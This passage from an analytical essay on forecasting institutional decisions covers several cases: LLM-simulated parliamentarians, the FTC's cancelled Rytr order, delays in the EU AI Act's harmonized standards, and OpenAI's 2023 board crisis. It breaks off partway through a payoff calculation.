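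Kreutner and colleagues then replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite side. Simulated members of the centrist groups mostly kept their votes, while those on the far left and the right changed theirs much more often. This weaker commitment among the simulated radicals would be a serious flaw in a forecast of a divided committee. Simulated debate may make this worse. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) cites work by Bandaru and colleagues in which debates between simulated speakers drifted left even when the speakers had opposing identities.

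The reasons that simulated members give are not a reliable check. Lucau and Voicu asked six models to explain the purpose of 15 Romanian bills and compared the answers with the official explanations. The models did well on standard legislation, such as bills that put EU directives into national law, but for politically unusual proposals they invented plausible reasons with no basis in the official record.

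## The US Federal Trade Commission's AI cases before and after its members changed

Members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often publish their reasons when they disagree with a decision, so forecasters don't have to simulate their reasoning. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. It typically has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. They decide by majority vote, but the chair largely controls the agenda. Commissioners issued 101 dissenting statements from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 34 in the previous five years, according to *Why Dissenting Statements by FTC Commissioners Matter*.

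At the end of 2024 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. A year later it had two Republicans and three empty seats.

### The complaint against Rytr

The FTC (2024) announced five cases involving AI on September 25, 2024. In four of them, it accused companies of making false claims about their products. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," and the other three companies had promised customers large incomes from online stores that supposedly used AI. All five commissioners voted for each of these four cases, which clearly fell within the FTC's traditional work (Arnold & Porter, *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses*, 2024).

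Rytr's case was more unusual. The company sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 tools, one of which wrote product reviews. A user could enter a few keywords and get a review full of details the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC claimed that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and that offering the tool was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews. The commissioners voted 3–2, with both Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, against.

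In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) objected that the complaint didn't identify any published review written with the tool. He argued that, on the majority's theory, companies that make pencils or printers would also be breaking the law. He accepted that the FTC could act against a product with no real use except deception, or against a seller that had reason to know a customer would use its product to deceive. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) added that the FTC shouldn't use settlements to get orders that a court would probably refuse. Each joined the other's dissent. After public comment, the FTC made the order final in December, again by a 3–2 vote.

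### Two forecasts from January 2025

Donald Trump became president on January 20, 2025, and made Ferguson chair. A forecaster might have asked whether the FTC would cancel the Rytr order on its own initiative during Trump's four-year term.

The historical rate suggests that the FTC almost certainly wouldn't cancel the Rytr order. It had reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. In one of those attempts, in May 2023, the FTC voted 3–0 to propose adding restrictions to its order against Meta. If "a handful" means five, we should expect 0.8 reopenings in four years. Even if only 200 orders were in force, the chance of any particular one being reopened in that time would be 0.4%, and the chance of it being cancelled completely would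 be lower still.

Companies can also ask the FTC to reopen an order, but they rarely do. Villafranco and deLorimier (2026) found three such requests since 1995 from companies under the FTC's own consumer protection orders. The FTC granted one in full and one in part, and suggested that the third company withdraw its request.

Counting seats gives a much higher probability. Lina Khan, the Democratic chair, was leaving, and a third Republican would normally take her seat. The commission would then have two members who had voted for the order, two who had voted against it and one newcomer. Suppose each dissenter would vote to cancel the order with probability 0.95 and the newcomer with probability 0.9. If both Democrats voted to keep it, all three Republicans would have to vote to cancel it, and the probability of this is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.81.

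That is the chance of cancellation if the commissioners vote, but a chair may not want to spend staff time on an old settlement, especially if the company hasn't complained. The overall chance of cancellation was 16% if the chance of a vote was 20%, and 41% if the chance of a vote was 50%.

A forecaster had some evidence that a vote was more likely than usual. One of the dissenters now controlled the agenda. In another dissent, on January 16, Ferguson (2025) had accused the outgoing administration of pushing through an unpopular agenda in its final hours. On January 23 Trump signed an executive order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," which called for an AI Action Plan. But nobody had yet told the FTC to review its old orders.

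### How the order ended

| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2024 | FTC announces the complaint and proposed settlement | 3–2 |
| December 16, 2024 | FTC makes the order final | 3–2 |
| March 2025 | Trump fires the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya | |
| July 2025 | White House publishes its AI Action Plan | |
| December 22, 2025 | FTC cancels the order | 2–0 |

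In the Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC's first action under the plan was to cancel the Rytr order, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

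The reasons closely followed the 2024 dissents. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and the new Republican commissioner, Mark Meador, concluded that the complaint had never described a violation of the law. They repeated Ferguson's comparison with pencils and cited Holyoak's dissent. The FTC must normally give a company 30 days to respond before changing an order on its own initiative, but Rytr consented and waived that right.

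Counting seats therefore predicted the direction and the reasons correctly, but the vote it predicted never took place. Holyoak had left by December, so if Slaughter and Bedoya had still been there and voted to keep the order, the vote would have tied 2–2 and the order would have survived. The Republicans could have canceled it 3–2 while Holyoak was still a member, but they didn't. A forecaster could not have learned from the published dissents that Trump would fire two commissioners.

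### A case chosen because it flipped

On the Rytr question, the 0.4% forecast from the historical rate gets a Brier score of 0.99, and the 16% forecast from the seat count gets 0.70. Both scores are bad because, under both forecasts, the order would probably survive. The seat count did better, but people discuss Rytr precisely because the FTC reversed itself. Even at the historical rate, the FTC had about a 55% chance of reopening at least one order during a four-year term. Someone who waits for a reversal and then looks for a dissent that foreshadowed it will make seat counts look more accurate than they are.

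A fairer test would cover every order that the old majority approved over Republican dissents, including those the new majority left alone. One order approved over such dissents barred ExxonMobil, which was buying the oil company Pioneer, from putting Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, on its board. The FTC finalized it 3–2 on January 16, 2025, with the same two dissenters as in Rytr. Holyoak called the FTC's reasoning "one of the most ludicrous theories of harm in its merger-enforcement history."

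Sheffield asked the FTC to cancel the order. By July 2025 the only commissioners were Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador. In the FTC's *Order Denying Petition to Reopen*, they denied his petition because only Exxon, as the party under the order, could file one, but they promised to consider his arguments for reopening the case on their own initiative. A forecaster who counted seats and knew the commissioners' views, but not the filing rule, would have wrongly thought the petition almost certain to succeed.

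### The AI cases the new majority kept

The FTC finalized its order against DoNotPay on January 17, 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional. When the Republicans canceled the Rytr order eleven months later, they cited DoNotPay as an example of the AI enforcement they would continue.

The historical rate and the seat count both predict that outcome, because reopenings are rare and Ferguson and Holyoak had voted for the case. In the spatial model, a unanimous vote means that even the members most skeptical of regulation preferred the proposal, so removing the Democrats doesn't change the result. The same reasoning applies to the three lawsuits over online stores, though the FTC had filed those in federal court and couldn't end them just by canceling its own order. A forecaster who knew only that the new administration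 wanted fewer restrictions on AI might have expected the FTC to drop all five cases.

A simple correlational rule would also have separated Rytr from the rest, without any knowledge of what the dissenters wrote. The rule is that 3–2 orders, but not 5–0 orders, are at risk after a change of majority. Commissioners' dissents and speeches are more useful for cases that nobody has voted on. In a speech two days after the Rytr vote, Ferguson (2024) named deceptive uses of AI that the FTC should pursue, such as a fake celebrity endorsement or a video that misrepresents what a product can do. Together with his dissent, this suggests that he would act against a company that lies about AI or knowingly helps a customer lie, but not against one whose tool merely could be misused.

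The FTC's next actions largely fit this description. On the day it canceled the Rytr order, it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews. Hogan Lovells noted that it was also investigating several AI companies' advertising, safety and handling of data. The new majority still pursued fake reviews but rejected one legal theory for doing so, so a predictor that used only the subject, such as "fake reviews" or "AI," would have misjudged the change.

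The orders the FTC kept may still end early. FTC settlement orders normally last 20 years, but in June 2026 Ferguson told his staff to examine whether that policy still makes sense (Swift and Vasant, *US FTC chairman may revamp 20-year antitrust, consumer protection orders*, 2026). The FTC had also asked for public comments on X Corp.'s request to cancel or modify a 2022 order about its use of account security data for advertising (Kelley Drye, *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, 2026). The X Corp. order isn't about AI, but a general change in how long orders last would affect AI companies too. Villafranco and deLorimier argue that long orders are especially risky for AI because the FTC may write them before anyone understands the technology well. They point to orders requiring companies to delete every model trained even partly on improperly obtained data.

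If the FTC shortened its orders, many could expire without being individually reopened. The historical rate of reopenings would then be of very little use for predicting how long an order will last. The dissents wouldn't help much either, because commissioners who voted for an order may still think 20 years is too long.

### Commissioners the president can dismiss

The firings changed the FTC's composition and may also have caused a norm change. The law that created the FTC let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump gave no such reason for dismissing Slaughter and Bedoya, according to the ABA Journal. Slaughter sued, and a federal judge ordered the government to reinstate her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court had upheld those limits. The Supreme Court put the order on hold and took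 the case (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*).

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the limits on removing FTC members violate the Constitution, and it explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and the other five conservative justices joined it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Roberts gave the Federal Reserve as an example of an office that might not hold executive power, but he made no such exception for agencies like the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee are equally exposed to removal.

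A commissioner who can lose her job over a vote may not vote as her past statements suggest. Suppose three commissioners would each independently support a case with probability 0.6 without pressure. A majority would then bring it 65% of the time. If the White House opposes the case and each supporter has a 50% chance of giving in, each votes yes with probability 0.3, and the chance of a majority falls to 22%. A seat count based on earlier dissents and speeches would still give 65%.

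It is hard to tell whether anything like this has happened. In Rytr, Ferguson voted as he had promised in 2024, so he would have voted the same way without pressure. A better test would be a case where a commissioner's published view conflicts with what the White House wants. The White House more plausibly affected the agenda, because the review of old orders began with its Action Plan. A forecaster who dated the change to the Court's ruling in June 2026 would be about fifteen months late, because commissioners had known since March 2025 that the president was willing to fire members.

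The FTC may become easier to predict in some ways. The president's position on AI could matter more than the five commissioners' separate ideal points, and a new president could replace the majority at once instead of waiting for terms to end. But presidents have no known position on most cases. A commission with no members from the other party will also probably publish fewer dissents, and it is hard to infer from unanimous votes by two or three allies where they would disagree.

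### Estimating what a regulator wants from what it does

When regulators don't publish dissents, economists have tried to infer their preferences from their decisions. Daniel McFadden set out a method in 1975 and, in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976), applied it to the California Division of Highways' choices between possible freeway routes. The method is to look for a decision rule that would explain the agency's choices, whether or not anyone there consciously followed it.

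Suppose one route costs $20 million more than another but spares 100 homes. If the agency is equally likely to choose either, it is behaving as if sparing a home were worth $200,000. From many route choices, a researcher can estimate how much weight the agency gives to each cost and benefit. McFadden also tested whether political factors influenced the routes. He treated the agency as a single decision-maker, so his results don't show how its choices would change under a new director.

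Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, went further and predicted what a different regulator would do. They studied California's regional water boards, which can fine wastewater plants for pollution. Each board has seven part-time members appointed by the governor. In the model, the regulator chooses penalties to minimize

compliance costs + γ × violations + ψ × penalties,

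where γ is the harm the regulator sees in each violation and ψ is the cost to the regulator of imposing another dollar of penalty. Plants know the penalties and decide how much effort to put into avoiding violations.

In the mid-2000s, the state introduced a computer system for tracking violations and a new office to support enforcement. Violations then became more likely to lead to a penalty, and the plants' reaction indicates how expensive compliance is for them. Kang and Silveira used this change to separate the plants' costs from the regulator's preferences. They could then calculate which values of γ and ψ would make the actual penalties the best choice for the boards.

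The median estimate of ψ fell from about 87 cents to 20 cents per dollar of penalty, while the perceived harm of a violation hardly changed. So the boards probably became stricter because enforcement had become easier, not because they cared more about pollution.

Kang and Silveira then used their model to see what would happen under different regulators. If every plant faced a regulator with the median preferences, differences in penalties between plants would shrink by only 11%, which could be due to chance. Most of the differences came from the plants' costs. They also tried a "green regulator" who considers every violation as harmful as the worst in their estimates and can impose penalties at almost no cost. Violations would fall by 51% and average penalties would rise by 77%, or to about 3.6 times as much per violation. A forecaster who applied these tougher penalties to the old number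 of violations would greatly overestimate total fines. The model avoids this mistake because it includes the plants' response, unlike the earlier example of a board whose weakest applicants stop applying.

These predictions concern hypothetical regulators, and the model only partly reproduces even the change it was fitted to. The share of quarters in which a plant had no violations rose from 77.1% to 84.3%, but in the fitted model it rises only from 78.9% to 80.5%, less than a quarter of the real improvement. Kang and Silveira consider the overall fit good, and the model does match average penalties fairly closely. Still, the gap in violations is a reason for caution about how well the model would predict a much larger change.

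The estimated preferences are also partly those of the staff, who propose each penalty. Between 2009 and 2015, the final amount differed from the staff's proposal in only 24% of cases. If a governor replaced all seven board members but the staff stayed, penalties might change much less than a model that assumes an entirely new regulator would predict.

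## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight, among other things. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to *harmonized standards*, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a provider that follows a standard counts as complying with the duties it covers once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider can also comply without a standard, but then has to work out for itself what is good enough.

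Two associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. Companies needed to know whether the standards would be ready before the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems took effect on August 2, 2026.

### From draft to legal effect

Under the common rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a European standard normally goes through five steps, and the Commission adds a sixth for harmonized standards:

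1. A working group writes a draft. National bodies appoint its experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity.
2. The committee's chair decides whether there is enough consensus to send the draft out.
3. In a 12-week *Enquiry*, national bodies collect public comments and vote.
4. The committee decides how to respond to each comment.
5. National bodies vote on the final text in a *Formal Vote*.
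6. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it.

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It doesn't require unanimity. The chair judges whether such opposition exists. If there is doubt, the committee can decide by a majority of its national members, but it has to record the opposition.

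The two national votes have exact thresholds, which depend on whether CEN or CENELEC leads the project. Abstentions don't count.

| Lead organization | Share of votes in favor | Weighted share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | At least 55% | Countries with at least 65% of the voting countries' population |
| CENELEC | More than half | At least 71% of weighted votes |

For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for members from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If countries with 280 million of the area's 450 million people vote yes, along with outside members representing another 170 million, the yes side has 73% of the total population but only 62% of the area's. For an ordinary CEN standard, 73% is enough if 55% of the members also vote yes. For a requested standard, the area's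 members make the final decision and can still reject it, according to CEN's *Voting policy*.

This system implements an EU regulation that took effect in July 2023 and reserved such decisions for the area's national bodies (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). A process model can represent this change exactly by changing whose votes count. But the change has little bearing on when the AI standards would be ready, because most of the delay came before any national vote.

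The working groups are much harder to model. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that it had no documents showing who employs the experts. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The campaign group believes that large technology companies dominate the work. A survey that JTC 21 launched in March 2025 found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both the group and the survey could be right, since the number of experts doesn't show who does most of the drafting. Without the experts' affiliations or positions, an outsider can't place them on a scale as political scientists do with legislators. The European Ombudsman has since asked the Commission for greater openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards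 for AI*, 2026).

### When would the standards be ready?

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. The expected date then moved several times.

| Source of the date | Expected delivery |
|---|---|
| Commission's request, 2023 | April 30, 2025 |
| Commission's revised request, 2025 | August 2025 |
| Slides on JTC 21's progress, 2025 | First standards in the second half of 2026 |
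| CEN and CENELEC's Technical Boards, October 2025 | Key standards by the last quarter of 2026 |

The slides, on file with the Council of the EU, showed the first standards arriving at about the time the high-risk duties would start to apply, or later. They gave readers good reason to doubt that a full set would be ready by August 2026.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a provider uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

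A forecaster could have started from how long standards usually take. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the global counterpart of CEN, says a standard typically takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Three years from the Commission's request is May 2026, two months before EN 18286 appeared. The official deadline allowed less than two years, so the ISO figure was a good reason to doubt that deadline from the start.

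But that forecast was partly lucky, because counting three years from the committee's creation would have given June 2024, and counting from the revised request would have given 2028. The forecast also gives the same date for every standard in the request. By the end of July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of them, EN 18286, so May 2026 was too early for all the others.

The historical figure also comes from committees whose work may have been easier. The slides attribute the delay to the technical complexity of the standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that the Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Adding inexperienced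 members changes a committee's composition and could slow the work even if everyone agrees on what the standards should achieve.

### Finding the slowest draft

A process forecast starts with where each draft stands and adds the time for the remaining steps. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave the position in November 2025:

- The working group on quality management had agreed unanimously on a draft, which was out for Enquiry until January 22.
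- The cybersecurity draft was with the Commission and the committee's leaders for a preview before its Enquiry.
- The risk management group was still working through requests to reconsider parts of its text.
- The groups on datasets and bias tentatively expected a working draft in December.

The fastest draft had about 27 weeks between the end of its Enquiry and August 2. In that time, the committee would have to deal with the comments, hold a second vote and publish the text, and the Commission would have to assess it. This was possible but left little room for delay. The drafts on datasets and bias had almost no chance of finishing by then.

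EN 18286 shows how long the later steps can take. The date of the second vote comes from the stage log in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Weeks since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Working group agrees on the draft | October 14, 2025 | |
| Enquiry closes | January 22, 2026 | 14 |
| Formal-approval vote closes | June 11, 2026 | 20 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | July 12, 2026 | 4 |
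| Commission's citation takes effect | October 14, 2026 | 13 |

EN 18286 took exactly a year to go from an agreed draft to legal effect. If the bias group needed six months to turn its working draft into an agreed one, and the later steps took as long as they did for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the bias standard in March 2027 and its citation would take effect that June. A forecaster in November 2025 didn't have these durations, but anyone who allowed a few months each for comments, voting and assessment would have reached a similar date.

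A provider that wants the full benefit of harmonized standards needs all of them, so it must wait for the slowest one. The 2023 request covered ten subjects. If each standard independently had an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance of having all ten on time would be only 11%. The drafts shared experts and problems, so they were more likely to succeed or fail together, but a forecaster who looks only at the average standard will still be too optimistic about the full set.

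The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman contained other warning signs. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission had also considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management systems, but ruled it out as a shortcut for quality management because its idea of risk was too different from the Act's.

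### The measures of October 2025

In mid-October 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, agreed on two exceptional measures. They would allow drafts that passed their Enquiry to be published without a Formal Vote. They also asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would receive "for information and final comments." Two weeks earlier, the boards had changed agenda selection by postponing new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

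The drafting group was a clearer change in norms than skipping the Formal Vote, which was already an option under CEN's February 2024 guidance. The members could stay the same, but most of them would now comment on a nearly finished text instead of negotiating it line by line.

Leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process and objected to handing the drafts to handpicked experts (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS.

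CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the measures were temporary and that everyone could still comment during the Enquiry. If a standard skipped the Formal Vote, the committee would deal with the comments in the next version, starting work on it immediately after publication. Their reply answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about consensus, because a critic's comment could no longer change the first version. The committee's chair also took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

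When a committee shortens its procedure, a process forecaster can remove the skipped steps from the estimate, while the ISO figure of three years stays the same. For EN 18286, 20 weeks passed between the end of the Enquiry and the end of the second vote. Without those weeks, the bias standard in the example above would be ready in late October 2026 instead of March 2027. On these assumptions, the committee could meet the Technical Boards' target of the last quarter of 2026 only by using the shortcut.

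The committee was allowed to skip the formal-approval vote, but judging by the stage log, EN 18286 still went through one, even though its draft had unanimous support in the working group. A forecaster who assumed that the committee would skip the vote would have expected publication in about February 2026, five months too early. The three-year rule was closer. The best forecast in October 2025 would have given some probability to each route, perhaps with more on the ordinary one after the project leaders objected.

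The measures may also have lowered the chance of a positive vote. Experts who feel excluded from the drafting could oppose the text more strongly during the Enquiry or persuade their national bodies to vote against it. Under the rules, working group experts should keep national positions in mind because a draft can fail later. A model that shortens the drafting time but leaves the chance of a positive vote unchanged would omit this possible effect.

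### Postponing the high-risk duties

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council agreed to the delay but set only fixed dates.

Negotiations broke down on April 29, 2026, but the two sides reached a provisional deal on May 7, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29 (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It took effect on July 27, six days before the duties would have applied.

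The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for duties on systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will start on August 2, 2028. Lawmakers cited the late standards, along with delays in guidance and in setting up national authorities.

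Neither forecasting approach predicted the postponement by itself. The process forecast showed that companies would face legal duties before they had most of the standards, but the Commission could have responded to this problem in several ways. The Act lets it write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing, and it could have published guidance or let the duties apply. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications but might fill the gaps with guidance. A forecaster who assumed that the reply covered every option would have missed the postponement.

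EU lawmakers had postponed their deforestation rules in December 2024 and some corporate sustainability reporting in April 2025, which was a useful hint. Most EU laws take effect on schedule, so a forecast based on the overall rate of postponement would have been low. The rate among laws that companies say they aren't ready for is probably much higher, but there are few such cases and it isn't obvious which ones to count.

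A process model became more useful once the Commission had made its proposal. Without an agreement by August 2, the original duties would apply. As in the negotiations over the EU's budget rules, failing to agree would have been damaging, so a deal was likely even after the talks broke down in April.

The postponement gives the committee more time to finish the remaining standards, but its members have less reason to accept a text they dislike. A model based on the drafting speed of early 2026 could therefore be too optimistic about 2027.

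### Delay as bargaining

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) analyzes this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards computers use to communicate over the internet. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" and don't hold formal votes. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial, the IETF took longer and longer to produce standards.

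In Simcoe's model, committee members choose between accepting the current proposal and waiting for another one. Waiting can improve the technology, but members may also wait to get a larger share of the benefits. As a simplified example, suppose two firms must both accept a draft that is worth 10 to the first firm, whose technology it uses, and 4 to the second. Each extra round of meetings reduces each firm's payoff by 1. The second firm expects two more rounds to produce a neutral design worth 7 to each firm. It refuses the draft because it expects to get 7 − 2 = 5 by waiting instead of 4. Both designs have a total value of 14, so the delay only reduces the firms' combined payoff by 4. If the first draft had been worth 7 to each firm, neither would have had a reason to wait.

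If each round reduces the second firm's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the firm would get only 3 by holding out, so it accepts the first draft. A nearby legal deadline can increase the loss from waiting in this way, and postponing the deadline reduces it again.

Simcoe tested the idea by comparing IETF documents that become official standards with those published only for information or as experiments, which firms have less to gain from influencing. He measured how commercial each working group was from the email addresses on its mailing list. More commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the standards but not for the other documents. This is good evidence that conflicts of interest cause delay, because a general increase in technical difficulty or workload should have slowed both kinds.

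This evidence isn't conclusive, since firms may be drawn to standards that are hard to write for other reasons. Simcoe was also explaining past delays, and his results don't show how accurately the model would forecast the date of a new standard. Applying the model to JTC 21 would require knowing whom the experts work for, which outsiders don't know. The committee also has to satisfy the Commission, so a quick compromise among firms could still fail the final assessment.

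Correlational research on the IETF has much more data. McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, collected 2.4 million emails and 8,711 published IETF documents. They too found that standards were taking longer to produce. They also built statistical models of which published protocols people later used, based on features of the documents, their authors and the discussions around them.

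Predicting which drafts will become standards is a different question. A model fitted only to published documents has no examples of failed drafts, so it can't show how they differ from successful ones. Its results would also be hard to transfer to the AI Act, where companies have a legal reason to adopt a standard even if they dislike it. JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential and had produced one harmonized standard by summer 2026, so nobody outside the committee could yet fit a similar model to its record.

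## The boards of AI companies: OpenAI and Anthropic

Company boards keep even more of their work private than the EU's standards committee does, but outsiders always learn when a chief executive leaves. Economists have used these departures to study how boards decide, some by modeling the decision process and others by correlating departures with performance.

### How rarely boards fire anyone

*Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) presents a process model of a board's decision to fire its chief executive. In the model, the board learns about the chief executive's ability over time from the company's profits and other signs, such as changes in market share or promising new projects. It fires the chief executive when it expects the gain from a replacement to exceed the cost of the change.

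US boards fired about 2% of chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. According to Knowledge at Wharton, which Taylor's business school publishes, severance, recruitment and disruption cost a company about $300 million per firing. In Taylor's model, boards that considered only that cost would fire 13% of chief executives a year. The model matches the actual rate only if boards behave as if a firing cost $1.3 billion. Taylor calls the extra $1 billion "entrenchment." It might reflect directors' reluctance to lose a friend or business ally, or a weak interest in shareholder value. The paper's abstract gives only a lower bound of $200 million for the total cost.

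Suppose directors expect a new chief executive to add $800 million to the company's value. A board that cared only about shareholders would replace the current chief executive, but a board that acts as if the replacement costs $1.3 billion would not.

The $1 billion is the amount that makes the model fit the low rate of firings, so it includes any cause of reluctance that the model leaves out. The average is also a poor guide to very large companies, since Taylor found roughly no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500. The 13% assumes that nothing else would change, but Taylor expects that fewer people would want such an insecure job, which is an example of the Lucas critique. Taylor adds that shareholders may accept a friendly board because it helps to attract talent.

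*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) is a correlational study. Companies don't have to say why a chief executive left, so Jenter and Lewellen estimated how many departures wouldn't have happened if the company's shares had done well, instead of trying to sort firings from retirements. Their main sample has 2,727 departures in 23,399 years of service, or 11.7% a year.

Their simpler method assumes that departures from the best-performing tenth of companies have nothing to do with performance. If P(x) is the chance of a departure at performance level x and P(top) is the chance in the top tenth, the chance of a departure caused by performance is

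(P(x) − P(top)) / (1 − P(top)).

The total chance was 18.7% in the worst-performing tenth of companies and 7.7% in the best, so the formula gives 12%. Across all companies, the method attributes 38% of departures to performance. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even at successful companies, attributes 55%. The usual way of identifying firings, from news reports and the chief executive's age, yields 619 firings in 20,435 years of service, or about 3% a year.

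The same data cast doubt on the standard process model of how boards learn, which assumes that a chief executive's ability never changes. Under that assumption, a board should give equal weight to every past year of performance, but real boards responded to the last three or four years and ignored earlier ones.

OpenAI was an unusual case for both methods. Until 2025 its board belonged to a nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the three outside directors owned no shares. A forecaster in early 2023 could have started from the 3% base rate and lowered it because the company was growing very fast. By Jenter and Lewellen's second method, performance-related departures are only 2.1% a year at the 95th percentile of performance.

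Taylor's reasoning suggests a higher figure. Directors with a duty to humanity might fire a commercially successful chief executive whom they didn't trust, and they might give no weight to investors' losses. But nobody has estimated how such a board weighs its mission against the disruption of a firing. The 13% for boards without entrenchment is one rough guess from a model of ordinary companies.

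### Six directors in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The remaining director, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, lost his position as chair and resigned that day. By late on November 21, Altman had agreed to return.

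Four votes out of six was the smallest possible majority, so removal would have failed if any one of the four had refused. Suppose each of them would support removal with probability 0.8. The chance of getting all four votes was then 0.8⁴ = 41% if they decided independently, and 80% if they always decided together. Their votes were not independent, because Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct.

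The board's composition also mattered. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine directors and removal would have taken five votes, so at least one of the three would have had to join the four directors who removed Altman. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. An outsider could have seen the three departures but had no record of votes or dissents from which to estimate the remaining directors' views.

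Someone counting the board's votes would have wrongly predicted that Altman would stay out after his removal. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, also signed it. The other three were still a majority, and no shareholder had the power to replace them.

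A model of the reversal has to include people who had no vote but could leave. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat. It offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to their colleagues. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Suppose a director values OpenAI at 10 with a new chief executive and its staff intact, at 4 with Altman back, and at 0 if the staff leave. Let q be the chance that they leave if he stays out. The director prefers to keep him out if

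10 × (1 − q) > 4,

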